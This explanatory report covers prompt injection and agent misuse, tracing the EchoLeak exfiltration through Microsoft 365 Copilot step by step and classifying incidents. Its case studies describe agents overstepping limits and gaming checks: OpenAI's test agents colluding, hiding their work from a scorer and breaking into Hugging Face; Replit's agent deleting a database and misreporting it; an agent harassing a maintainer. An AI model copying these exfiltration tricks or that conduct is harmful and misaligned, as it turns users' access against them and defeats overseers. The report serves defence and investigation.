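# Prompt injection and agentic misuse: how attackers turn AI systems against users and others

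## What it means for an attacker to hijack an AI system

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The text can come from a web page, an email, a shared document or a comment in a code repository. When language models could only write answers, a successful injection mostly produced an embarrassing one. Developers have since connected models to mailboxes, browsers, payment methods and servers, so an injection can now make a model delete messages or send private files to a stranger.

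An attacker can also misuse an AI system without hijacking it, by running it as a customer or owner to commit fraud or break into other people's computers. In both cases a person intends the harm, unlike when a model causes harm through its own choices, such as by manipulating the user it is talking to.

### An assistant that reads email

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) says more briefly, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

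Suppose someone asks an agent that manages their mailbox to summarise the morning's messages. The model at the centre of the agent only produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. It receives that text as tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the surrounding software has to replay the whole conversation every time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*.

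The text that this software assembles is the model's context. For the mailbox agent, it starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the format for requesting them. The user's message follows. The model then writes a request to fetch the morning's mail, known as a tool call. The software finds this request in the model's output, fetches the messages, adds them to the end of the context and runs the model again. The context is now a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the words of everyone who emailed that address overnight.

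Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, asks what happens if an email instructs the user's AI assistant, by name, to find any password-reset emails, forward them to an outside address and delete the evidence. If the model generates the matching tool calls, the surrounding software will carry them out because they look exactly like tool calls that serve the user, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a bug in the mail server.

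### Instructions and data in one sequence

The data scientist Riley Goodside drew public attention to the weakness on 11 September 2022. Goodside told GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a text into French, but the text was itself an order to ignore the directions and output a joke. GPT-3 output the joke, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, the company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022 under the label "command injection".

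Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. A careless website builds a database query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor types into a field such as the username box. A visitor who types a piece of a command can then get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had two such slots, but injections in the data slot still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison had added a note saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

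In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine executes commands and stores data as separate operations, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they prevent SQL injection.

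Developers try to mark the boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text in a modern model's context as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models represent these labels internally. They trained small classifiers, or probes, to read from a model's internal activity which label a piece of text carried. The training text was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only from the labels. In a test on a short conversation about gardening, how the text sounded affected the probes' readings more than its label did. When the whole conversation was labelled as user text, the passages originally written as the model's reasoning still registered as the model's reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of only 2%.

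Attacks also succeed more often when models show this same confusion. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack worked 2% of the time where probes measured the least confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but they also tested the link more directly by rewording injected text that imitated a model's reasoning. When they kept the argument but removed the style, the share of successful attacks fell from 61% to 10%. Probes need access to a model's internals, so the evidence for closed commercial models is only behavioural.

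Injected text often fails. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page that an agent had to summarise, at most 2% of attempts succeeded, except on one small model, where 26% did. They attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks, which would leave the models open to unfamiliar ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent results from Google DeepMind. By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A swarm of AI agents that kept revising its attacks could still make Gemini models call tools unrelated to the user's request, although the researchers had switched off the safeguards outside the model. Willison calls 99% a failing grade in this field because an attacker can keep trying,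 and a database defence that failed one time in a hundred would have let attackers empty people's bank accounts decades ago.

It is less clear whether the flaw is permanent. An ordinary model turns a given word into the same internal numbers whether the word appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the numbers for data, so that data and instructions differ from the start. Models built this way separated the two better, even without safety training, but the method does not guarantee separation.

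Even if every word were correctly labelled, an agent would still have to work out which requests in an email its user would want it to carry out. A database never needs a username to change what a query does, but people want an assistant to act on what it reads, for example by accepting an invitation or paying an invoice.

### Who the adversary is

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. On 15 September 2022, three days after the term "prompt injection" appeared, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. People immediately wrote posts that made it recite its instructions or, in an exchange Willison singled out, threaten to overthrow the president. The victim was the start-up, because strangers had replaced its instructions with their own.

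Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through content it reads while working, so the attacker never needs to open the application. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks software only to score a CV, in which the applicant has hidden a line of text telling the software to approve them for interview.

A jailbreak is an attempt by a model's own user to make it do what its safety training forbids. Its wording can look much like that of an injection, so it is more useful to distinguish the two by who the adversary is, as Kurakin and colleagues also do. The adversary in an indirect injection is a third party, and the user is often the victim. Closing the user's account deals with a jailbreaker, but after an indirect injection it may punish the person whose mail the attacker stole.

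Common usage is looser than this. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two widely used catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, also file jailbreaks under prompt injection. A product advertised as protecting against "prompt injection" may therefore cover either problem or both.

Indirect injection entered the research literature in February 2023 with *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues, who observed that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the user. They built mock assistants on OpenAI models, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, by placing instructions in the invisible comments of a web page open beside it.

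One mock assistant read a hostile email and forwarded it to other people, whose own assistants might then read it. Another saved part of the attack to its memory. After a reset, the attacker regained control as soon as the user asked the assistant to read the last conversation. The researchers say an attacker might also steal data, commit fraud, control the assistant remotely, slant its summaries or make the service too slow to use.

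These demonstrations showed what was possible in early 2023. The mock tools returned prepared content, and injections aimed at GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, were much less effective inside larger programs. But attacks on today's agents still rely on the same basic fact, that retrieved text can act as a command.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, published by the systems architect Norm Hardy in October 1988, tells a "nearly true" story from a company that rented out computer time. Users of the company's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had special permission to write usage statistics in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file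 as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the user exploited the compiler's right by asking it to act. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and its user's. It "serves two masters" and had no way to express which one it was acting for when it opened a file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. The mailbox agent fits this description because it is allowed to read and send its owner's mail, and a stranger without that permission tries to use the agent's by emailing it. Perplexity (2026), which runs agents for millions of users, particularly emphasised confused-deputy behaviour in its response to a US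 government request for information on agent security.

Hardy's solution is harder to apply to AI agents. He wanted the compiler to hold a separate "capability" for each file, a reference that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would then use its own capability for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. This works because a programmer can decide in advance which permission belongs to which job. In an agent, the model makes that decision while it runs, based on a context that includes the attacker's text. David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do.

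### The attacker as a third party

AI manipulation can involve an attacker as well as the model and its user, though accounts of it usually consider only the latter two. In one test session that Greshake and colleagues ran in 2023, an injected instruction told a chatbot to persuade its user without raising suspicion. A researcher playing an ordinary user asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. It learned that the user was a journalist, obtained a name and began to press a link on them, with talk of an exclusive community and a code made specially for them. The model came up with this flattery to serve the attacker's aim, but anyone who read only the transcript would conclude that the model itself had set out to manipulate its user.

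Harm of this sort is out-of-frame harm: the two-party picture misses it because a third party steers the system. It takes two forms.

Hijacking means that an outside attacker steers someone else's agent, either through injected text or through a malicious component, such as an extension the owner installs. (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" more narrowly, for a type of indirect prompt injection.) The attacker gains the victim's access. The agent is already logged in, can open the victim's files, and sends messages from an address that colleagues trust. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attacker to extract private data with one crafted email.

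Weaponisation means that an attacker runs an agent as its user or owner to harm third parties. The agent can do work for the attacker, such as writing fraudulent messages or searching a network for weak points, faster and perhaps more skilfully than the attacker could. It does not give the attacker access to the victim, so the attacker still has to break in or deceive someone, and may first have to jailbreak the model. The victim may never have used an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations, including cases of espionage since 2025.

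A single attack can combine the two forms. Kurakin and colleagues built a swarm of agents to find text that would hijack another agent, and the targets' resistance fell markedly as the attacking models became more capable. A criminal with a similar tool could have one agent write an email that hijacks someone else's agent.

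## Deciding whether an attacker, the model or an accident caused the harm

When an agent deletes a database, its log can look much the same whether a hidden instruction told it to, its owner wanted the data gone, or it mistook the live system for a test copy. An investigator can separate these cases with four questions:

1. Did any person want this harm?
2. If so, did that person give the agent its task, or reach it through content or a component?
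3. Would the harm stop if someone removed the attacker's text or component?
4. If nobody wanted the harm, did the model pursue an aim that no one gave it, or miss an ordinary hazard?

If the person who set the task wanted the harm, they weaponised the agent. If someone else wanted the harm and reached the agent through an email, a web page or an extension, they hijacked it, provided that the harm depended on what they planted. When nobody wanted the harm, it counts as autonomous misbehaviour if the model was pursuing an aim no one gave it, and as an accident if the model overlooked a danger that a careful worker would have noticed.

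A person counts as an attacker only if they wanted the particular harm that occurred. A company that gives an agent far too much access may be negligent, but it doesn't want the agent to destroy anything.

Finding an attacker's text doesn't prove that it caused the harm, because injections often fail. An agent might read a hostile web page, ignore it, and then delete the wrong folder for an unrelated reason. An investigator can test this by rerunning the agent with and without the suspect text, keeping the model, tools and other context the same, and comparing how often the harm occurs. Each version needs several runs because a model's output varies. In a case like EchoLeak, removing the crafted email would stop the leak. Removing an outdated manual could also stop an agent from running a command in it that wipes a disk, but that case is an accident because the manual's author intended no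 harm.

When nobody wanted the harm, two scales that the evaluation organisation METR (2026) uses to rate incidents are useful. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deceptiveness is how much it did to avoid detection or hide evidence. An agent that overwrites a file because it mistook it for a scratch copy has failed to notice a hazard. The evidence of misbehaviour is much stronger if the agent notes in its reasoning that the file is off limits and then finds another way to overwrite it.

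### A chatbot that phishes its own user

In a 2023 test by Greshake and colleagues, a chatbot urged its user to follow a link. Under the four questions, this counts as hijacking. The researchers, playing the attacker, wanted the user to follow the link and used an injected instruction to make the model promote it. The user had asked only about the weather, and without the injection the chatbot would have had no reason to promote that link.

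*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI incidents reported on X, describes a case with no known attacker. Over several months, the chatbot Grok told a user that human teams were reviewing the user's suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. It gave ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, but the review system did not exist. If the report is authentic and the context contained no hidden instruction, the false story came from the model. Even then, it is unclear whether the model was pursuing a goal, because language models also invent plausible details when they lack information.

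These conversations could look alike to the two users, since each chatbot told a false story and kept it up. They differed in what the software had put into the model's context without showing the user. A link that benefits an outsider is a useful clue to hijacking, but confirming or ruling it out requires the full context.

Some cases combine two causes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also describe an agent that controlled the reserves of a cryptocurrency. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, a modest sum in another cryptocurrency, and persuaded it to pay. The agent sent 5.2% of the total token supply, worth about $270,000, and the token's price fell by 60%. The stranger's manipulation explains why the agent paid, but not why it paid so much more than the stranger asked for. The four questions are clearer when asked separately about the payment and its size.

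### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a tool that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app in July 2025. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

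Nobody wanted the deletion, and neither SaaStr nor Replit has described any planted text. It is harder to say whether the agent overlooked a hazard or pursued an aim of its own. SaaStr's team had not realised that Replit used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. The agent also incorrectly told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable, but this may have been a mistake, because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. However, it disobeyed an explicit order, and SaaStr says it tried to conceal what it had done.

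Fortune (2025) reports that the agent said it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. This confession is weak evidence because a model answers questions about its past conduct by generating likely text from the conversation, and an apology is likely when an angry user asks for an explanation. The agent's reasoning and tool calls from just before the deletion would be better evidence, but neither SaaStr nor Fortune published them.

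The public evidence about the deletion fits an accident better than misbehaviour, because the agent had nothing obvious to gain and sharing a database between testing and live use is an ordinary hazard. That conclusion is provisional, because the agent also broke the freeze and allegedly concealed what it had done. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its system for restoring data and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases would limit the damage from an agent that makes a mistake or ignores instructions, though SaaStr doubted that the changes would enforce a freeze.

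Second-hand accounts of this case can be unreliable. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated explanation, describes the data loss as permanent, but SaaStr and Fortune both report that Lemkin recovered the data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

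OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository by creating folders whose names spelled out the message. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

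Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they began looking for ways to trick it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets and used them to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

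The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face was autonomous misbehaviour, though to Hugging Face it would have looked like weaponisation, a coordinated intrusion by another company's agents. OpenAI had told the agents to pass a test by hacking assigned programs, and its instructions allowed only the specified vulnerability. It had not told them to trick the scorer or break into another company. METR traced the break-in to the agents' own search for ways to cheat and found that they recognised it as out of scope. The evidence for autonomous misbehaviour is much stronger here than in the Replit case because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

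The message board makes the cause harder to assign, because text from outside an agent's own task steered it, much as an injection would. One agent sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Without the board, an attack on this scale probably would not have happened. But no human attacker wrote the messages, and the agent that started the board was looking for a way to cheat before it posted there, so that aim cannot have come from the messages.

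METR's account also has limits. The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable. Agents also falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, though all the falsification that METR found was small in scale. The scope agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the report explains the agents' aims better than their willingness to pursue them.

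### The agent that turned on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched the maintainer's past work and personal information and published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom".

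The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run agents on their own computers. An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file that both the owner and the agent can edit. The blog post was weaponisation if the owner ordered it, and probably autonomous misbehaviour otherwise.

Shambaugh examined the agent's public activity and found that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night. A person could hardly have done this by hand, so software was almost certainly doing the work. But the owner could still have told the agent to retaliate, either at the start or along the way.

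The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the owner's statement in a fourth post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reprinted. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post in advance, and described giving the agent only short replies, such as telling it to respond to comments without asking. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but the classification depends on whether the owner did tell the agent what to say.

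The personality file is milder than the blog post. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should not stand down when it was right, but also should not be an asshole. The owner didn't know when some of the more combative lines had entered the file, so the agent may have written them. Outsiders can't check this, because the owner is anonymous and no record of their private messages is public.

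Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are the estimates of one person, who was also the target, but giving odds seems right here. The evidence supports no firmer conclusion than that this was probably autonomous misbehaviour by an agent with a careless owner.

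In an earlier post, Shambaugh argued that it matters little whether the owner ordered the attack, because either way software can now harass people easily and untraceably. That is largely true for the person under attack, but the distinction matters more for preventing the next case. If the owner gave the order, stopping the owner removes the cause, but if nobody did, other careless owners could get the same result from an equally mild file.

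### What reports on X can and cannot show

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London rated the matplotlib case 8 out of 9, the highest score in their collection. They searched for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. Their headline figure of 698 incidents includes both, so it is not a count of scheming alone.

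The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts published on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 on how strongly they showed that scheming-related behaviour had occurred.

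A score of 5 required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence could be incomplete, the behaviour minor or the credibility in some doubt. Merging reports of the same event reduced the 895 posts that scored 5 or more to 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or higher.

The scoring was fairly reliable. On 52 test posts, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77. But the experts and Claude judged the same posts, and a convincing fake screenshot could fool both.

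Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the rise. Greater use of agents might explain it, since OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the same five months, but nobody knows how many agent sessions ran without trouble. The researchers say they cannot tell from these figures whether models became more inclined to scheme.

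Merging duplicates also introduced errors. The researchers' software had grouped five posts about Replit, and a manual check split them into five separate incidents. One described the deletion of a database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, which matches Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the collection period began. Another was a later report of the same deletion. Two more described Replit's agent wiping the same codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. A few such errors hardly change a total of 698, but they show that a post's date can be a poor guide to when an incident happened.

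A posted screenshot can leave out the evidence needed to tell an attack from misbehaviour by the model. The researchers told Claude to give a score of 0 to jailbreaks, prompt injections and deliberate misuse, unless the AI went beyond what the person had engineered. Claude could follow this rule only if the post revealed the attacker. Someone whose agent obeyed a hidden line on a web page might see only an agent behaving strangely, and post that. Some of the 698 incidents could therefore be hijackings rather than autonomous misbehaviour, and the posts alone cannot show how many.

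Reports on X can still show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, if the evidence is genuine. They can also provide leads, as in the matplotlib case, where an owner's statement and activity records later emerged. The researchers add that the more serious harms they found, including deleted databases, may have resulted from poor understanding of instructions or consequences, which would make them accidents.

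### What the classification changes

The class of an incident affects who is to blame, who can prevent a repeat and which records an investigator should secure first.

| Class | Whose intent matters | Who can fix the fault | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | The outside attacker's | The agent's developer, and whoever hosts the planted text or component | Everything the agent read, in the form it received it, and the version of each component |
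| Weaponisation | The user's or owner's | The AI provider, which can close the account, and the police | Instructions, account and payment records, tool calls |
| Autonomous misbehaviour | Nobody intended the harm, but the operator may have been careless | The company that trained the model, and the operator who can stop it | Model version, standing instructions, reasoning, the means to rerun the agent |
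| Accident | Nobody intended the harm, but the designer or operator may have been careless | The product's designer, and the person who sets the agent's permissions | Permissions, system settings, backups, the user's instructions |

It is safest to keep all of this evidence until the cause is clear. A web page can change within minutes, so saving its address is not enough. The matplotlib case shows the value of keeping every version of a file that an agent can edit. The Hugging Face case suggests also storing transcripts where the agent cannot alter them.

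The evidence may also be spread across several organisations. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from different providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. According to The Decoder, METR wants people investigating autonomous misbehaviour to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, as well as having logs. Someone investigating a hijack can often learn enough from the planted text and the agent's permissions.

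### Whether one weakness explains every class

One objection to this scheme is that all four classes result from the same weakness, which is that models are poor at judging whom to obey. A hijacked agent obeys a stranger, a weaponised one obeys a criminal, Replit's agent disregarded its user, and the agents at OpenAI took assignments from one another. METR offers some support for this objection. It notes that the agents at OpenAI may have treated messages on the board as instructions and that, according to one researcher, training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. If the objection is right, better judgement about whom to obey would prevent all four classes of incident, and classifying them would add little.

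Weaponisation is the clearest case in which an agent can cause harm even when it correctly identifies its user, because the user is a criminal. An agent that always obeyed its user and nobody else would resist injected text, but it would also be an excellent tool for fraud. To prevent that, the model has to refuse some of its user's requests, which requires judgement about harm.

The Hugging Face agents don't fit the objection well either. They discussed OpenAI's rules at length and worked hard to get around them, so they seem to have understood whose rules applied. In the Replit case, only one person was giving instructions. Even an agent determined to obey Lemkin could have destroyed the data if it didn't know that its test database was also the live one.

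A fix also has to be more reliable against an attacker than against accidents. If a safeguard makes accidental deletions a hundred times rarer, users can expect about a hundredth of the losses, but an attacker facing the same safeguard can keep trying.

The objection may still be partly right, because the same confusion about authority could make agents both vulnerable to injected text and too willing to follow other agents. Researchers could test how much this confusion explains by training a model to recognise whose instructions to follow, then checking whether it also breaks fewer explicit limits when only one person is giving instructions. A large improvement would suggest that hijacking and autonomous misbehaviour have more in common than these cases indicate.

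## Tracing an indirect prompt injection from hidden text to harmful action

An indirect prompt injection causes harm in five stages. The attacker places text somewhere, and an agent retrieves it during ordinary work. The model treats the text as an instruction. The agent then uses permissions it already has, and finally it sends data out or changes something. The attack fails if any stage fails, and each stage leaves different evidence for an investigator.

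*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, uses a similar sequence, with extra stages for attacks that persist or spread and for recovery. It stresses that the text can take effect long after it is placed. Logs from the day of the harm may therefore not include the moment the attacker got in.

EchoLeak is a good attack to trace because its discoverers published every step. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, made Copilot leak private data by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in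 May, and the details became public on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025).

### Placing the text

The attacker must be able to write somewhere that the agent will later read, which is usually easy. The EchoLeak attacker had no account at the organisation and could not open Copilot, but needed only an employee's email address. Other agents read text from many more places. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public hacking competition in which attackers could write in messages, reviews, code comments, descriptions of proposed code changes, and the sidebars and adverts of web pages.

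Anyone who opened EchoLeak's email could read it, although attackers sometimes make their text invisible. The email was worded as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, which got it past Microsoft's first defence, a classifier meant to stop injections before they reach the model. Ravia blames the classifier's failure on a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can use almost any topic, tone or language.

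The evidence at this stage is the text itself. An email is good evidence because it includes a sender, a time and a record of its route, and it stays in the mailbox until someone deletes it.

### Retrieving it during ordinary work

The email has no effect until Copilot fetches it. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. It adds the most relevant passages to the model's context, and the model uses them to answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

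Search systems of this kind often convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. A short email about one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one covering many routine workplace subjects, assuming that Copilot would split it into parts and index each separately. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked. It still retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia does not say how often.

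EchoLeak is known as a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything. They did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the attacker's email. Reddy and Gujral assume only that the victim occasionally makes requests such as a summary of recent emails, which is a common use of Copilot.

The most useful trace here is a record of which passages the software retrieved for each question, because it connects the email to a particular answer, which the answer itself may not do. Copilot normally names its sources, but the attacker had written that the recipient should never mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed that instruction.

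### Treating the text as an instruction

The model's context now contains the employee's question, some internal documents and an outsider's email. The attack continues only if the model acts on the email as if its sender were entitled to give orders. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an "authority mismatch".

EchoLeak's email contained instructions for its reader to put the most sensitive information in the context into a web address. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", because an untrusted email made the model use unrelated trusted data. Copilot was also what Hardy calls a confused deputy. Ravia considers the scope violation the clearest warning sign in the attack.

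This stage is the hardest to observe because ordinary logs don't show when a model starts following the injected instructions. An investigator needs the full context, the model's exact output, and its reasoning if the provider has kept it. With the full context, the investigator can also rerun the question without the email.

### Using authority the agent already holds

A hijacked agent is useful to an attacker only if it can reach something the attacker can't. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so the attacker didn't have to bypass any access controls.

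Ravia writes that the attack could leak any data in the model's context. The context included the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for the question, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It did not include every file in the company, so an employee who asked about parental leave would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a planned takeover.

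The attack leaves an access record that looks normal, because the employee's own assistant opened documents that the employee was allowed to see. Agents that can act also leave tool calls, but these may look normal too. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the injected text tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Such an agent routinely marks emails as read.

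Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The agent's final answer is not a reliable substitute. In their competition, an answer could pass a scenario's tests only if it concealed the attack. Answers passed in about 53% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, and in about 24% of those where Claude Opus 4.5 did. Real attackers may find concealment harder, because the competitors could read the earlier conversation before writing their text.

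### How a product detail let the data out

Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the researchers had to get the data out through its answers. A web address can carry data because the browser sends the whole address to the server, including anything added at the end. If a model writes a link to an attacker's server with a secret in the address, the server receives the secret when someone opens the link.

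Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites before showing an answer. But Copilot's answers use Markdown, a notation for formatting text, which allows more than one way to write a link. The filter missed a form that puts the address separately from the words the user clicks, so Aim Labs could now steal data if the employee clicked the link.

With an image, the user didn't have to click. A browser automatically requests an image from its address to display it, so a model that writes an image with a secret in its address can make the browser send the secret as soon as the answer appears. The link filter had the same gap for images.

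The browser still blocked the image, because Microsoft's content security policy allowed the page to load images only from a list of approved domains. The researchers then looked for a service on an approved domain that would fetch other addresses on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Microsoft Teams had no such condition. The browser sent Teams a request containing the secret, and Teams passed the secret on when it contacted the attacker's server.

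The injection compromised the model equally in all these versions. Whether the data escaped depended on how the page handled links and images, and on what one Teams service would fetch. If the page had loaded images only when the user asked for them, the attack would again have needed a click.

Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, hostile text and a way to send data out (the "lethal trifecta"). In an earlier case, from 2024, a message planted in a public channel made Slack AI, an assistant for a workplace chat service, leak data from a victim's private channels through a link (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026).

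The victim would have noticed little in EchoLeak's last stage, which Reddy and Gujral say would have looked like a broken link or image. Network logs would have shown a browser contacting a Microsoft service, which is normal in a company that uses Microsoft 365. The unformatted text of Copilot's answer is better evidence because it contains the full web address, including the stolen data.

### EchoLeak's severity and the lack of known victims

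EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US standards agency NIST scored it 7.5. GCVE's copy of the vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that both said the attack works over a network and requires no privileges or user action. Unlike NIST, Microsoft also judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary and that an attacker could alter some data.

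In March 2026, Microsoft used the same one-sentence description for another Copilot flaw, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists with a score of 7.1. That flaw required the user to do something, and its harm stayed within the affected component, so the difference in user interaction explains only part of the gap between 9.3 and 7.1.

A severity score estimates how much damage a flaw could do, whether or not anyone has used it. Microsoft's advisory, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists EchoLeak as not exploited and fully fixed, with no action required from customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

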